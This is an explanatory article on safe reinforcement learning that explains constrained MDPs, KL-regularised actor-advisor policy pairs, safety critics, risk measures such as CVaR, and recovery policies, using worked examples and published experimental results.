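# Safe reinforcement learning with an actor and an advisor: KL-regularised policy pairs

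## The problem and the two policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning deals with cases where some of those errors can do damage, as with robots, vehicles or medical treatment plans. One family of methods divides the work between two policies, or decision rules: an actor that learns to collect reward and a risk-averse advisor that avoids harm. A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence keeps the actor's behaviour close to the advisor's and, in some versions, also keeps the advisor close to the actor.

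Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains the standard vocabulary at length. At each step, an agent observes the state s of its environment (the position and speed of a robot, say), takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and arrives in a new state. If the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy but not the environment.

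The agent's score over a whole run, or episode, is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach rewards sooner. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, J(π).

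That definition does not include harm. A designer who wants the agent to avoid harm has to represent it somewhere in the problem, and the obvious place is the reward.

### Why one weight on harm is hard to set

Suppose a robot has to cross a workshop and must choose one of three actions. *Fast* earns a reward of 10 and ends in failure 10% of the time. *Careful* earns 6 and fails 1% of the time. *Stop* earns 0 and never fails. The episode ends after that action, so the return is the reward. If we subtract a penalty w for each failure, the actions score 10 − 0.10w, 6 − 0.01w and 0 on average. The best policy always chooses *fast* when w is below about 44.4, *careful* when w is between that value and 600, and *stop* when w is above 600.

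If the workshop's owner can tolerate failures in 5% of crossings, the best policy takes *fast* four times in nine and *careful* the rest of the time, which earns about 7.78. No choice of w singles out this policy. As w increases, the optimal policy's risk jumps from 10% to 1% at w = 44.4, where the two actions tie and every mixture of them is equally good.

The same difficulty arises in real training problems, though the arithmetic is less clean. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, describe a robot that reaches for a target among obstacles. A low collision penalty leads to reckless movement, and a high one discourages exploration. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) measured the difficulty in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*. They trained simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque under 25%,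 and tried several fixed weights on torque. With a weight of 0.1, the swimming robot still broke the limit, at 32.8%, and its reward fell from 94.4 to 16.5. With the same weight, the running robot, HalfCheetah, used only 13.9% torque, far below the limit, and its reward fell from 2,989.5 to −0.4. None of the four weights they tried on the humanoid, from 0 to 100, met the limit.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) seem right to argue in *Position* that a weight sets the rate at which task performance is traded against harm, whereas a safety requirement sets a level of harm. Finding a weight that produces the required level takes trial and error, with a full training run for each guess. In one of their examples, it took seven runs to find a weight that gave a neural network 50% sparsity (half its parameters at zero). They also show that the search can fail whatever weights are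 tried. If the curve of achievable trade-offs between performance and harm is non-convex at the required level, every weight either breaks the requirement or reduces harm more than it requires. They limit their criticism to non-negotiable requirements and accept that a fixed weight may be better when harm is one soft preference among several.

Penalising only the excess over the limit, so that a policy within the limit incurs no penalty, is of limited help. *CSPO* (2026) explains that smooth penalties of this kind generally match the original problem only as the penalty weight goes to infinity, and that large weights make training noisy and can leave the policy overly conservative.

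### Constraints and their prices

The alternative is to keep harm out of the reward altogether. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds to the MDP a second signal, the cost c(s,a), and a limit d. The problem becomes:

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_c(π) is the expected discounted sum of costs under the policy. In the workshop the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so J_c is simply the probability of failure, and the owner's limit is d = 0.05.

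The usual way to solve a CMDP brings the weight back but lets it move. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the combined objective, the Lagrangian, as

L(π,λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Training improves the policy for the current λ, measures its cost, and then adjusts λ by a small step α:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d)).

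If the policy breaks the limit, λ rises and harm is penalised more heavily. If the policy stays below the limit, λ falls. This number is the Lagrange multiplier, which Kushwaha and colleagues interpret as the price of the constraint. In the workshop, its value at the optimum is 44.4 units of reward per unit of failure probability, or 0.44 per percentage point, and moving the owner's limit from 5% to 6% raises the best attainable reward by 0.44. The best policy for a CMDP sometimes has to randomise, a property that the survey traces to Eitan Altman's 1999 book. It has to in the workshop because neither *fast* nor *careful* alone has a failure probability of exactly 5%.

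An adaptive multiplier improves on a fixed weight in some tasks but not all. On the swimmer, Tessler and colleagues' adaptive method kept torque at 24%, within the limit, and earned a reward of 72.7, while the only fixed weight that met the limit, 100, earned 11.7. On HalfCheetah, the adaptive method earned 1,547.1, but its torque of 26.7% was slightly over the limit. On a two-legged walker, however, the fixed weight of 0.1 met the limit and earned 823.5, while the adaptive method earned 591.6.

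Even when the multiplier works well, two problems remain. First, the constraint applies to an average. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) points out that a policy can therefore count as safe even if an episode contains a few unsafe actions. Second, the multiplier is adjusted in response to harm that occurs during training. The same paper notes that SAC-Lagrangian, a leading method of this type, finds a safe policy only at the end of training and may be unsafe before then. This hardly matters in a simulator, but it is most of the problem on a physical robot, and it is the main reason for adding a second policy that can already act safely.

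### The actor and the advisor

The actor, written π, is the policy trained to obtain task reward. The advisor, written μ, is a risk-averse policy that influences or limits the actor. Yang and colleagues, for example, first train the advisor in a controlled environment where accidents are acceptable, using the cost signal and no task reward. The actor then starts on the real task, and a regularisation term pulls it towards the advisor while its own behaviour is unreliable. Because the advisor's training doesn't depend on a task reward, one advisor can serve many actors with different tasks.

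The label "actor-advisor" comes from *The Actor-Advisor* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2019), which multiplies the two policies' action probabilities and uses no KL penalty. KL-regularised pairs are a family of methods that several groups reached by different routes, with no standard algorithm or agreed name. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) adds to the actor's training loss a weighted distance between the actor's action probabilities and those of a safe agent. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) starts from the neuroscience of separate systems for reward and pain, and makes each policy the reference point for the other. It treats harm as negative reward rather than as a CMDP constraint, and the agent is meant to learn from its failures.

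Closely related methods use the same two roles but link them differently. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues) combines the outputs of a learned policy and a safe controller. *RECREG* (2026) replaces the actor's proposed action when the situation looks unsafe.

| Work | Name for the actor | Name for the advisor | Link between them |
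|---|---|---|---|
| Plisnier and colleagues | actor | advisor, advisory or backup policy | multiplied probabilities |
| *SARL* | task agent | virtual safe agent | distance penalty |
| Yang and colleagues | student | guide | KL penalty, shared control |
| Tian and colleagues | RL policy | policy regularizer | weighted combination |
| Wang and Uchibe | goal-seeking policy | pain-avoiding policy | KL penalties in two-way coupling |
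| *RECREG* | task policy | backup (safe) policy | action replacement |

A name can also suggest an advisor that the method doesn't have. The safety mechanism in *Guardian* (2025) is a fixed rule that marks each action in each state as permitted or forbidden, not a second policy.

### Measuring how far apart two policies are

A penalty on the gap between actor and advisor needs a measure of the gap. KL divergence compares two probability distributions, here the two policies' action probabilities in one state:

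D(π‖μ) = Σₐ π(a|s) · ln( π(a|s) / μ(a|s) ).

The divergence D(π‖μ) is the average over actions, weighted by the actor's probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of the actor's probability to the advisor's. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Swapping the policies gives D(μ‖π), which is weighted by the advisor's probabilities and usually has a different value.

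Take a state with two actions, *go* and *wait*. The actor gives each a probability of 0.5. The advisor gives *go* 0.01 and *wait* 0.99. Then

D(π‖μ) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.61 nats,

D(μ‖π) = 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats.

The first figure is larger because half the actor's behaviour consists of an action the advisor rarely takes. The second figure weights that action by only 0.01. Either divergence can be infinite while the other stays finite. If the advisor never takes *go*, D(π‖μ) is infinite and D(μ‖π) is only 0.69. If the actor always takes *go* and the advisor keeps its original probabilities, D(μ‖π) is infinite, because the actor has dropped an action that the advisor uses, and D(π‖μ) is 4.61.

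An infinite penalty is awkward to train on. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) therefore smooths its safe reference policy so that every action has some positive probability. This keeps the divergence finite, but the penalty no longer rules out any action completely.

*Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) both call the divergence from the learning policy to its reference "reverse" and the opposite one "forward". These names depend on which policy is the reference, so when actor and advisor learn from each other, the same quantity is reverse for the actor and forward for the advisor. It is clearer to call D(π‖μ) the actor-to-advisor KL and D(μ‖π) the advisor-to-actor KL.

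In a typical method the divergence enters the actor's objective at every step, with a weight β, the KL coefficient:

maximise the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ − β · D(π‖μ) in state sₜ ).

Wang and Uchibe use this form, with 1/η in place of β. A large β keeps the two policies close. The sum runs over the states that the actor visits, so a disagreement in a state it never reaches adds no penalty. Unless the method adapts β during training, Ramirez and colleagues' objection to fixed penalties also applies here, because β sets the trade-off between reward and closeness to the advisor but doesn't specify a level of risk.

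In the workshop, give the advisor these probabilities:

| Action | Reward | Failure probability | Advisor's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 10 | 10% | 0.02 |
| careful | 6 | 1% | 0.58 |
| stop | 0 | 0% | 0.40 |

If this advisor chooses every action, it earns 0.02 · 10 + 0.58 · 6 = 3.68 on average, with a failure risk of 0.02 · 10% + 0.58 · 1% = 0.78%. An actor that only maximises reward always takes *fast* and earns 10 at 10% risk. Its actor-to-advisor KL is ln(1/0.02), or 3.91 nats. The KL is 0.54 nats for an actor that always takes *careful* and 0.92 nats for one that always stops, even though stopping never fails. KL divergence measures how far the actor departs from the advisor's action probabilities, so it tracks danger only to the extent that those probabilities do.

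## How a risk-averse advisor is made

The workshop example assumed an advisor with suitable probabilities. To build one, a designer chooses a measure of risk to keep low, trains a safety critic to estimate the future cost or probability of failure after an action, and derives a policy from those estimates.

### Choosing a risk measure

Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 0 in 95% of episodes and 20 in the other 5%. Its expected cost is 0.05 · 20 = 1. If any cost above zero counts as a failure, its failure probability is 5%. Its conditional value at risk (CVaR) over the worst tenth of episodes is 10, because half of those episodes cost 20 and the other half cost 0. A second policy that costs exactly 1 in every episode has the same expected cost, but its failure probability is 100% and its CVaR is 1.

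| Policy | Expected cost | Failure probability | CVaR, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 95% of episodes, 20 in 5% | 1 | 5% | 10 |
| 1 in every episode | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The first policy is better by failure probability, and the second is better by CVaR. If any failure destroys the robot, the size of the cost hardly matters and failure probability is the natural choice. If cost accumulates, as with time spent in a hazardous area, CVaR is more informative.

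Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, define CVaR for the worst fraction α of episodes as

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1,

where F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes does not exceed. With α = 0.1, the integral covers a stretch of 0.05 at cost 0 and a stretch of 0.05 at cost 20, which gives 1, and dividing by 0.1 gives 10. A common shortcut averages all costs at or above the 90th percentile. Here the 90th percentile is 0, so every episode qualifies and the shortcut returns 1, the plain mean. The two definitions agree for continuous distributions.

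The choice of measure matters in practice. Tetteh and Fleming tested, on three simulated navigation tasks, five standard methods that limit expected cost, with a budget of 25 per episode. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. On the easiest task, one method, CPO, had a mean cost of 19, which is within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

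Another candidate is the entropic risk measure, which averages the exponentiated return and then takes the logarithm of the result. Its risk-averse form is roughly the mean return minus a multiple of the variance. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) show why this measure is difficult to train on. When they fitted a network directly to the exponentiated return on a simple pole-balancing task, the learning signal almost vanished in the risk-averse settings and exploded in the risk-seeking ones. Their method avoids this by working with logarithms.

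### Learning a safety critic

An advisor needs to know the risk of an action before taking it. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a critic for failure probability. Let c(s) be 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise, and let failure end the episode. The critic satisfies

Q_c(s,a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ_c · E[ Q_c(s′,a′) ],

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's next action, and γ_c is a discount factor for failures. In words, a failed state has a value of 1, and any other state-action pair has the discounted average value of what follows it. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides over recorded transitions. *Recovery RL* (2020) adopts the same recursion.

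A low value can mean that failure is unlikely or that it is distant. With γ_c = 0.9, an action that leads to certain failure on the next step has a value of 0.9. A 10% chance of failure on the next step, with no danger afterwards, has a value of 0.09, while certain failure 22 steps away has a value of 0.098. But without the discount, the equation for a safe state that leads only back to itself becomes Q_c = Q_c, which any number satisfies. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) studies this lack of a unique solution and warns that an approximately safe set of states is not, by design, safe.

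The critic's values also depend on which policy acts next. If the training data come from an early, random policy, even a careful action looks dangerous because reckless ones follow it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on a policy that the critic restricts. They give zero probability to any action whose Q_c(s,a) is above a threshold ε and rescale the rest. In the workshop, a threshold of 5% removes *fast*, so probabilities of 0.5 for *fast*, 0.3 for *careful* and 0.2 for *stop* become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. This is the simplest way to get an advisor from a critic, but the advisor can be no better than the critic's estimates.

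### Estimating the bad tail

A critic for CVaR has to estimate more than an average. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, extend Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards a policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. Their method, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, uses two networks, one for the mean Q_c(s,a) of the future cost and one for its variance V_c(s,a). It treats the cost as Gaussian, that is, bell-shaped, which gives the tail directly:

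CVaR_α = Q_c(s,a) + k_α · √V_c(s,a), with k_α = φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α.

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. The factor k_α is about 0.20 for α = 0.9, 0.80 for α = 0.5 and 1.75 for α = 0.1, so a smaller, more risk-averse α puts more weight on uncertainty about the cost. Training follows the usual Lagrangian method, with this CVaR replacing expected cost in both the objective and the updates to λ. This produces one policy that seeks reward under a strict tail constraint. A designer can use it as an advisor, or use the same critic with a different reward.

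In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard. Each step inside the hazard counted 1 toward a limit of 15. The team trained each method three times and ran 300 test episodes.

| Method | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst tenth | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, limit on the mean | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
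| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian kept its mean cost within the limit, but its worst episodes had higher costs than those of plain SAC. Only the strictest version of WCSAC kept the cost of the worst tenth of episodes under 15, and it had the lowest return of the five. The nearly risk-neutral version (α = 0.9) had lower cost and higher return than SAC-Lagrangian, which is a little surprising because their objectives are so similar. Part of that gap may be chance, since each had three training runs.

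The formula can underestimate the worst costs because it assumes a Gaussian distribution. The policy that costs 20 in 5% of episodes has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4.36, so the formula gives 8.65 for the worst tenth, but the true value is 10. For the worst twentieth it gives 9.99, half the true value of 20. In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) found the same kind of error in training and replaced the Gaussian with a quantile critic. This network takes a fraction u and returns the u-quantile of the cost. Averaging its outputs for u between 1 − α and 1 gives the CVaR.

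On a navigation task with several hazards and a limit of 25, the Gaussian version trained on the worst half of episodes (α = 0.5) ended with a worst-half cost of 38.29 and a return of 19.50. The quantile version reduced the cost to 22.60, but its return was only 9.23. On a harder task, in which a simulated car presses buttons among moving obstacles, the Gaussian version had a worst-half cost of 62.97 and a return of 7.06, while the quantile version had a cost of 20.13 and a return of 0.64. Each version had ten training runs. The Gaussian version's λ settled at a small value while the policy was still unsafe, apparently because the critic's estimate was already below the limit.

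A quantile critic can also underestimate risk. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) objects that WCSAC sets λ from its critic's own estimate, so an underestimate early in training leaves the penalty too weak. Tetteh and Fleming instead set λ from the costs of completed episodes, using a quantile critic on a task with many hazards and a budget of 25. As they strengthened the penalty, return fell towards zero, but the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130. On simulated walking and running tasks, several methods brought the worst-tenth cost within budget and kept their return, including ordinary Lagrangian methods trained with a lower limit. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that tail control depends on whether a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. If they are right, a better critic won't give an advisor tail control on a task where such episodes are rare.

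### Overestimating failure on purpose

Errors in a safety critic are not equally harmful in both directions. If the critic overestimates an action's risk, the agent loses some reward. If it underestimates the risk, the agent may take the action and fail. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore bias the critic upwards. They train it to minimise

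w · ( average Q_c on recorded actions − average Q_c on the current policy's actions ) + ½ · (recursion error)².

The first term lowers the estimated failure probability of actions in the data and raises it for actions that the current policy is likely to choose. The two effects largely cancel for familiar actions, but the estimate rises for actions that the policy is likely to choose and has rarely tried. The weight w sets the size of the bias.

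When the agent acts, it samples up to 100 actions from its policy and keeps only those with an estimated risk below a threshold ε. If none qualifies, it takes the least risky one. The threshold is (1 − γ) times the gap between the permitted failure probability χ and the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 3% and a previous failure rate of 1%, ε is 0.0002. If the previous failure rate exceeds χ, the threshold is negative and the agent always takes the least risky action it sampled.

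Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit the average KL divergence between the policy before and after each update to δ. This divergence compares two versions of one policy, not an actor with an advisor. They prove that, with high probability, the updated policy satisfies

failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + γ · A · √(2δ) / (1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, and A is the largest change in expected future failures that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state. A larger Δ lowers the bound, but the bound can still be loose. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 · A and the overestimate subtracts only 100 · Δ, so Δ has to be 14 times A before the two cancel.

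The experiments covered five simulated tasks: a point robot and a car in mazes with traps, a robot arm that pushes a block without toppling it, the same arm keeping a block inside a boundary, and a four-legged robot that walks without falling. With χ at 3% and four training runs per method, the conservative critic cut catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with comparable or better task reward. Failures still occurred when χ was zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. Failures fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Yang and colleagues note in their 2022 article that this method guards against errors in the estimated average but not against the spread of outcomes around it, which CVaR measures.

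### Training the advisor in a learned model

An advisor can learn partly from imagined failures. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, train their agents with DreamerV2. This algorithm learns a world model, a network that predicts how the game will continue after each action. They add a cost predictor and train two policies on imagined 15-step sequences. The actor maximises predicted reward, and the advisor, which they call the "safe policy", minimises predicted cost. The advisor takes over when the model predicts that the actor is likely to break a safety rule within the next 30 steps.

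Two safety critics estimate the actor's cost beyond the end of each imagined sequence. The training target uses the lower estimate to prevent overestimation, which Goodall and Belardinelli worry would make the agent too conservative. Bharadhwaj and colleagues made the opposite choice.

The method was tested on two Atari games. In *Assault*, the rules were not to be hit by a laser and not to overheat the gun. In *Seaquest*, the rules covered enemy hits, oxygen and when the submarine may surface.

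| Game | Violations without / with shielding | Best score without / with shielding |
|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 11,726 / 8,579 | 34,753 / 57,504 |
| *Seaquest* | 15,697 / 4,889 | 11,400 / 7,040 |

Violations fell by 27% and 69%. Each figure comes from a single training run of 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual length, and Goodall and Belardinelli present the results as preliminary. Their guarantee on the accuracy of the predicted violation probability assumes that the world model is correct. A later paper, *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024), extends the approach beyond Atari.

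### What an advisor needs beforehand

All these methods learn from examples of harm, so some harm has to happen first, in reality or in a substitute for it.

| Work | Needed before or during training | Where the failures happen |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | a failure signal and a practice environment | mostly in practice, before the real task |
| *Recovery RL* | a failure signal and recorded data | partly in the recorded data |
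| Yang and colleagues, WCSAC | a cost signal and a cost limit | during training |
| Bharadhwaj and colleagues | a failure signal only | early in training |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | expert labels for unsafe states | during training, while the model is inaccurate |

The practice environment might be a simulator, a slow-moving robot or a setting with a human supervisor. Bharadhwaj and colleagues require the least, only a signal when the agent fails, and accept that an agent learning about failure this way must fail at least a few times. Their walking robot also started with a controller already trained to keep it standing.

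Other methods rely on prior knowledge instead of failures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues list earlier work that requires a default safe controller, human demonstrations plus a function that checks whether a state is safe, or a complete list of unsafe states. Goodall and Belardinelli describe an earlier shielding method that needs a simulator it can query during play. If even one real failure is unacceptable, the designer needs prior knowledge of this kind or failures that someone else has already recorded.

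### The advisor that does nothing

Minimising cost alone gives an advisor no incentive to be useful. Yang and colleagues (2021) give a small example with two states, in which moving earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, while staying put earns and costs nothing. They use it to criticise limits on expected cost. Over two steps, a policy that moves with probability 0.9 has an expected cost of 1.8, which is within a limit of 1.95, but it exceeds that limit in 81% of episodes. If we minimise only cost in this example, the best policy never moves. Its expected cost, failure probability and CVaR are all zero, so changing the risk measure does not solve the problem.

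In the workshop, the same objective produces an advisor that always chooses *stop*. Goodall and Belardinelli's safe policy has a bonus for randomness, which makes this outcome less extreme but doesn't make the advisor more useful. With a bonus weight of 0.05, the workshop advisor chooses *stop* 51% of the time, *careful* 42% and *fast* 7%. With a weight of 0.005, it chooses *stop* 88% of the time. At either weight, the probabilities depend only on the danger of each action, so the 6 units of reward from *careful* have no effect. Any policy that learns only from punishment could end up the same way on its own.

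Inaction is the safest policy in only some environments. In *Assault*, a player who does nothing gets hit, so the advisor has to learn to dodge. A robot that stops inside a hazard incurs a cost at every step, and Yang and colleagues saw robots get stuck this way early in training. This may partly explain why Tetteh and Fleming's most heavily penalised policies earned almost no reward and still had episodes with very high costs.

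Where inaction is safe, the advisor needs another reason to act. WCSAC keeps the task reward and constrains the tail of the cost distribution. In the robot experiment, it also subtracted 0.2 from the reward at every step, which discourages standing still. Srinivasan and colleagues first train their policy on a simpler task and then remove only the actions that the critic rates as too risky, so the policy keeps its preferences among the rest. In the workshop, a reward-seeking policy with *fast* removed chooses *careful*, so an advisor of this kind can recommend something other than stopping.

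## How advice changes the action that is executed

Advice changes the executed action through a rule that combines it with the actor's preference to produce one action. A program can multiply the two policies' probabilities and draw an action from the result, hand control to the advisor when the actor's proposal looks dangerous, or let a second policy alter the proposal.

In the workshop, the advisor's probabilities for *fast*, *careful* and *stop* were 0.02, 0.58 and 0.40. Suppose an actor partway through training has probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Multiplying the two policies' probabilities for each action gives 0.016, 0.087 and 0.020. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.123, gives combined probabilities of about 0.13, 0.71 and 0.16. With switching, suppose the advisor takes over whenever the actor proposes *fast* and draws an action from its own probabilities. The robot then goes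 *fast* in 0.80 · 0.02 = 1.6% of crossings. With editing, suppose the second policy changes every *fast* to *careful* and leaves other proposals alone. The robot then never goes *fast*.

| Rule | fast | careful | stop | Mean reward | Failure risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| actor alone | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 8.90 | 8.2% |
| advisor alone | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 3.68 | 0.8% |
| multiplication | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 5.54 | 2.0% |
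| switching | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 3.84 | 0.8% |
| editing | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5.70 | 0.95% |

Switching earns little because this advisor often stops. Editing looks good partly because we chose the edit by hand, whereas a real editor has to learn it. The table also describes only one moment in training. The actor keeps adapting to whichever rule is in use, which can change the results a lot.

### Multiplying the probabilities

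Plisnier and colleagues build the multiplication into the actor's neural network. The network computes the actor's probabilities π(a|s) from the state, takes the advice μ(a|s) as a second input, and outputs the mixture

m(a|s) = π(a|s) · μ(a|s) / Σ_b π(b|s) · μ(b|s),

from which the program draws the action. Training uses policy gradient, a method that makes actions more likely if high returns followed them. It minimises

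−Σₜ Rₜ · ln m(aₜ|sₜ),

where Rₜ is the discounted reward from step t onwards. The important detail is that the logarithm contains m and not π. Policy gradient is valid only if the executed actions come from the same distribution that the loss contains.

Suppose instead that the advisor forces *careful* every time and the loss contains ln π(careful). The action earns 6, so each update makes *careful* more likely. If we subtract 10 from every reward, the best action stays the same, but *careful* now earns −4, so each update makes it less likely and *fast* more likely. The robot never executes *fast*, so no experience corrects the drift. By contrast, when an actor samples its own actions, a constant added to all rewards cancels out on average.

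With the mixture in the loss, the logarithm splits into three terms:

ln m(a) = ln π(a) + ln μ(a) − ln Σ_b π(b) · μ(b).

If the advice is deterministic, with probability 1 on one action and 0 on the rest, the sum reduces to π(a) for the forced action. The first and last terms cancel and ln μ(a) is zero, so the gradient is zero and the forced step doesn't update the actor. If the advice is uniform, the same constant multiplies every action and cancels in the normalisation, leaving m = π and ordinary policy gradient. A designer can therefore turn the advice off by supplying a vector of ones.

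Advice between these extremes biases the choice. In one experiment, Plisnier and colleagues weaken the advice by adding 1 to each of the advisor's probabilities. In the workshop, this change would raise the mixture's probability of *fast* from 0.13 to 0.73 and its risk from 2.0% to 7.5%. A KL penalty is a soft form of the same multiplication, and its coefficient sets the advisor's strength.

The safety experiment uses a simulated robot on a square table. The robot can move forward by 0.005 of the table's width or turn by 0.1 radians. It earns a reward of 100 for docking at roughly the right angle at a charging station in the middle of the table, and loses 50 if it falls off. It starts in a corner, about 100 forward moves from the station. A hand-written backup policy forces a turn when the robot is too close to an edge and facing it. A second hand-written rule turns the robot when it is near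 the station at the wrong angle. At all other times the advice is neutral.

The robot learned slowly without advice. With the mixture in the loss, it learned faster and better than an ordinary policy-gradient agent for which the same two rules only overrode actions. Plisnier and colleagues report learning curves but not the number of falls. The experiment supports the training method, but both rules were active together, so it doesn't show how much the backup policy and the docking hint each contributed.

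The same product rule had appeared a year earlier in *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2018), which tested it with simulated human advice in a grid world of five rooms. An agent that received 700 pieces of advice ended with a slightly better policy than one that received 10,000 punishments for wrong choices. Unlike punishment, advice also comes before the action, so it can prevent a mistake. According to a footnote in the paper, PPO, a more robust relative of policy gradient, diverged when advice overrode even a few of its actions.

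The 2018 paper also shows that an actor can learn to cancel advice. If the actor gives an action a probability of 1, the mixture does too, as long as the advisor's probability for that action isn't zero. In the workshop, an actor that gives *fast* a probability of 0.999 and divides the rest equally between the other actions goes *fast* 97.6% of the time, at a risk of 9.8%. Plisnier and colleagues count this as an advantage because human advice can be wrong, but it is a serious weakness when the advice is right and concerns safety. A reward-seeking actor has a strong incentive to cancel such advice. Only an advisor probability of exactly zero rules an action out, so Plisnier and colleagues use deterministic advice for safety rules.

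### What an overridden actor fails to learn

An actor whose actions are sometimes overridden has to learn which situations lead to an override and what happens after one. The 2018 paper gives a small example. In the first state, one action earns 1 and ends the episode, and the other leads to a second state. In the second state, one action earns 10 and the other loses 10, but bad advice always forces the actor to take the losing action. The actor's best response is therefore to take the 1 in the first state.

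Q-learning values a state by the best action available in it. If it learned before the advice began that the second state can yield 10, it keeps that value, goes there every time and loses 10. SARSA, a similar algorithm that uses the action actually taken, learns the correct value of −10. Policy gradient also learns to avoid the state, because it uses the returns it received.

If an advisor prevents every accident, the actor's experience contains no accidents. Even though the advice is good, the actor can then keep proposing a dangerous action indefinitely if its learning algorithm ignores whether the actor or the advisor chose each action.

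### Handing control to a recovery policy

In *Recovery RL*, the actor learns from task reward alone, and the advisor learns to minimise the safety critic's estimate of future failure. (Delegative reinforcement learning also hands steps to an advisor, but there the agent itself chooses when.) Each step runs as follows:

1. The actor proposes an action.
2. The safety critic estimates the risk of that action.
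3. If the estimate is above a threshold ε, the robot executes the advisor's action. Otherwise it executes the proposal.
4. The program stores the executed action for training the critic and the advisor. For training the actor, it stores the proposed action, together with the reward and next state that actually followed.

The relabelling in the last step solves the problem of the overridden actor. In the workshop, whenever the actor proposes *fast*, the advisor acts and earns 3.68 on average. With relabelling, the actor learns that proposing *fast* is worth 3.68 and proposing *careful* is worth 6, so it switches to *careful*. Without relabelling, *fast* appears in the actor's data only when the advisor happens to choose it, and it earns 10 in those cases, so the actor keeps proposing it. In a simulated task where a robot had to pull one block from a group without toppling the others, *Recovery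 RL* rarely succeeded without relabelling.

Because the critic discounts distant failures, its discount factor and the threshold together determine how early the advisor takes over. One navigation task used γ_c = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, so the advisor took over when certain failure was at most five steps away (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A maze task used 0.5 and 0.15, which reduced this distance to two steps.

The researchers compared methods by the ratio of successful episodes to constraint violations over all of training, and tuned every method for that ratio. In six simulated tasks, with ten runs each, *Recovery RL* achieved a ratio 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. They also tested it on a surgical robot arm that had to reach a target using camera images without touching printed obstacles. Its ratio was about three times higher there, but they ran each method only three times and included only two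 competitors, one of which ignored safety.

When a violation did occur, the researchers checked whether the advisor was already in control:

| Task | Violations with the advisor already in control |
|---|---|
| maze | 83–86% |
| block extraction | 95–98% |
| block extraction with a moving obstacle | 27–55% |
| maze from images | 58–72% |
| surgical robot arm | 0% |

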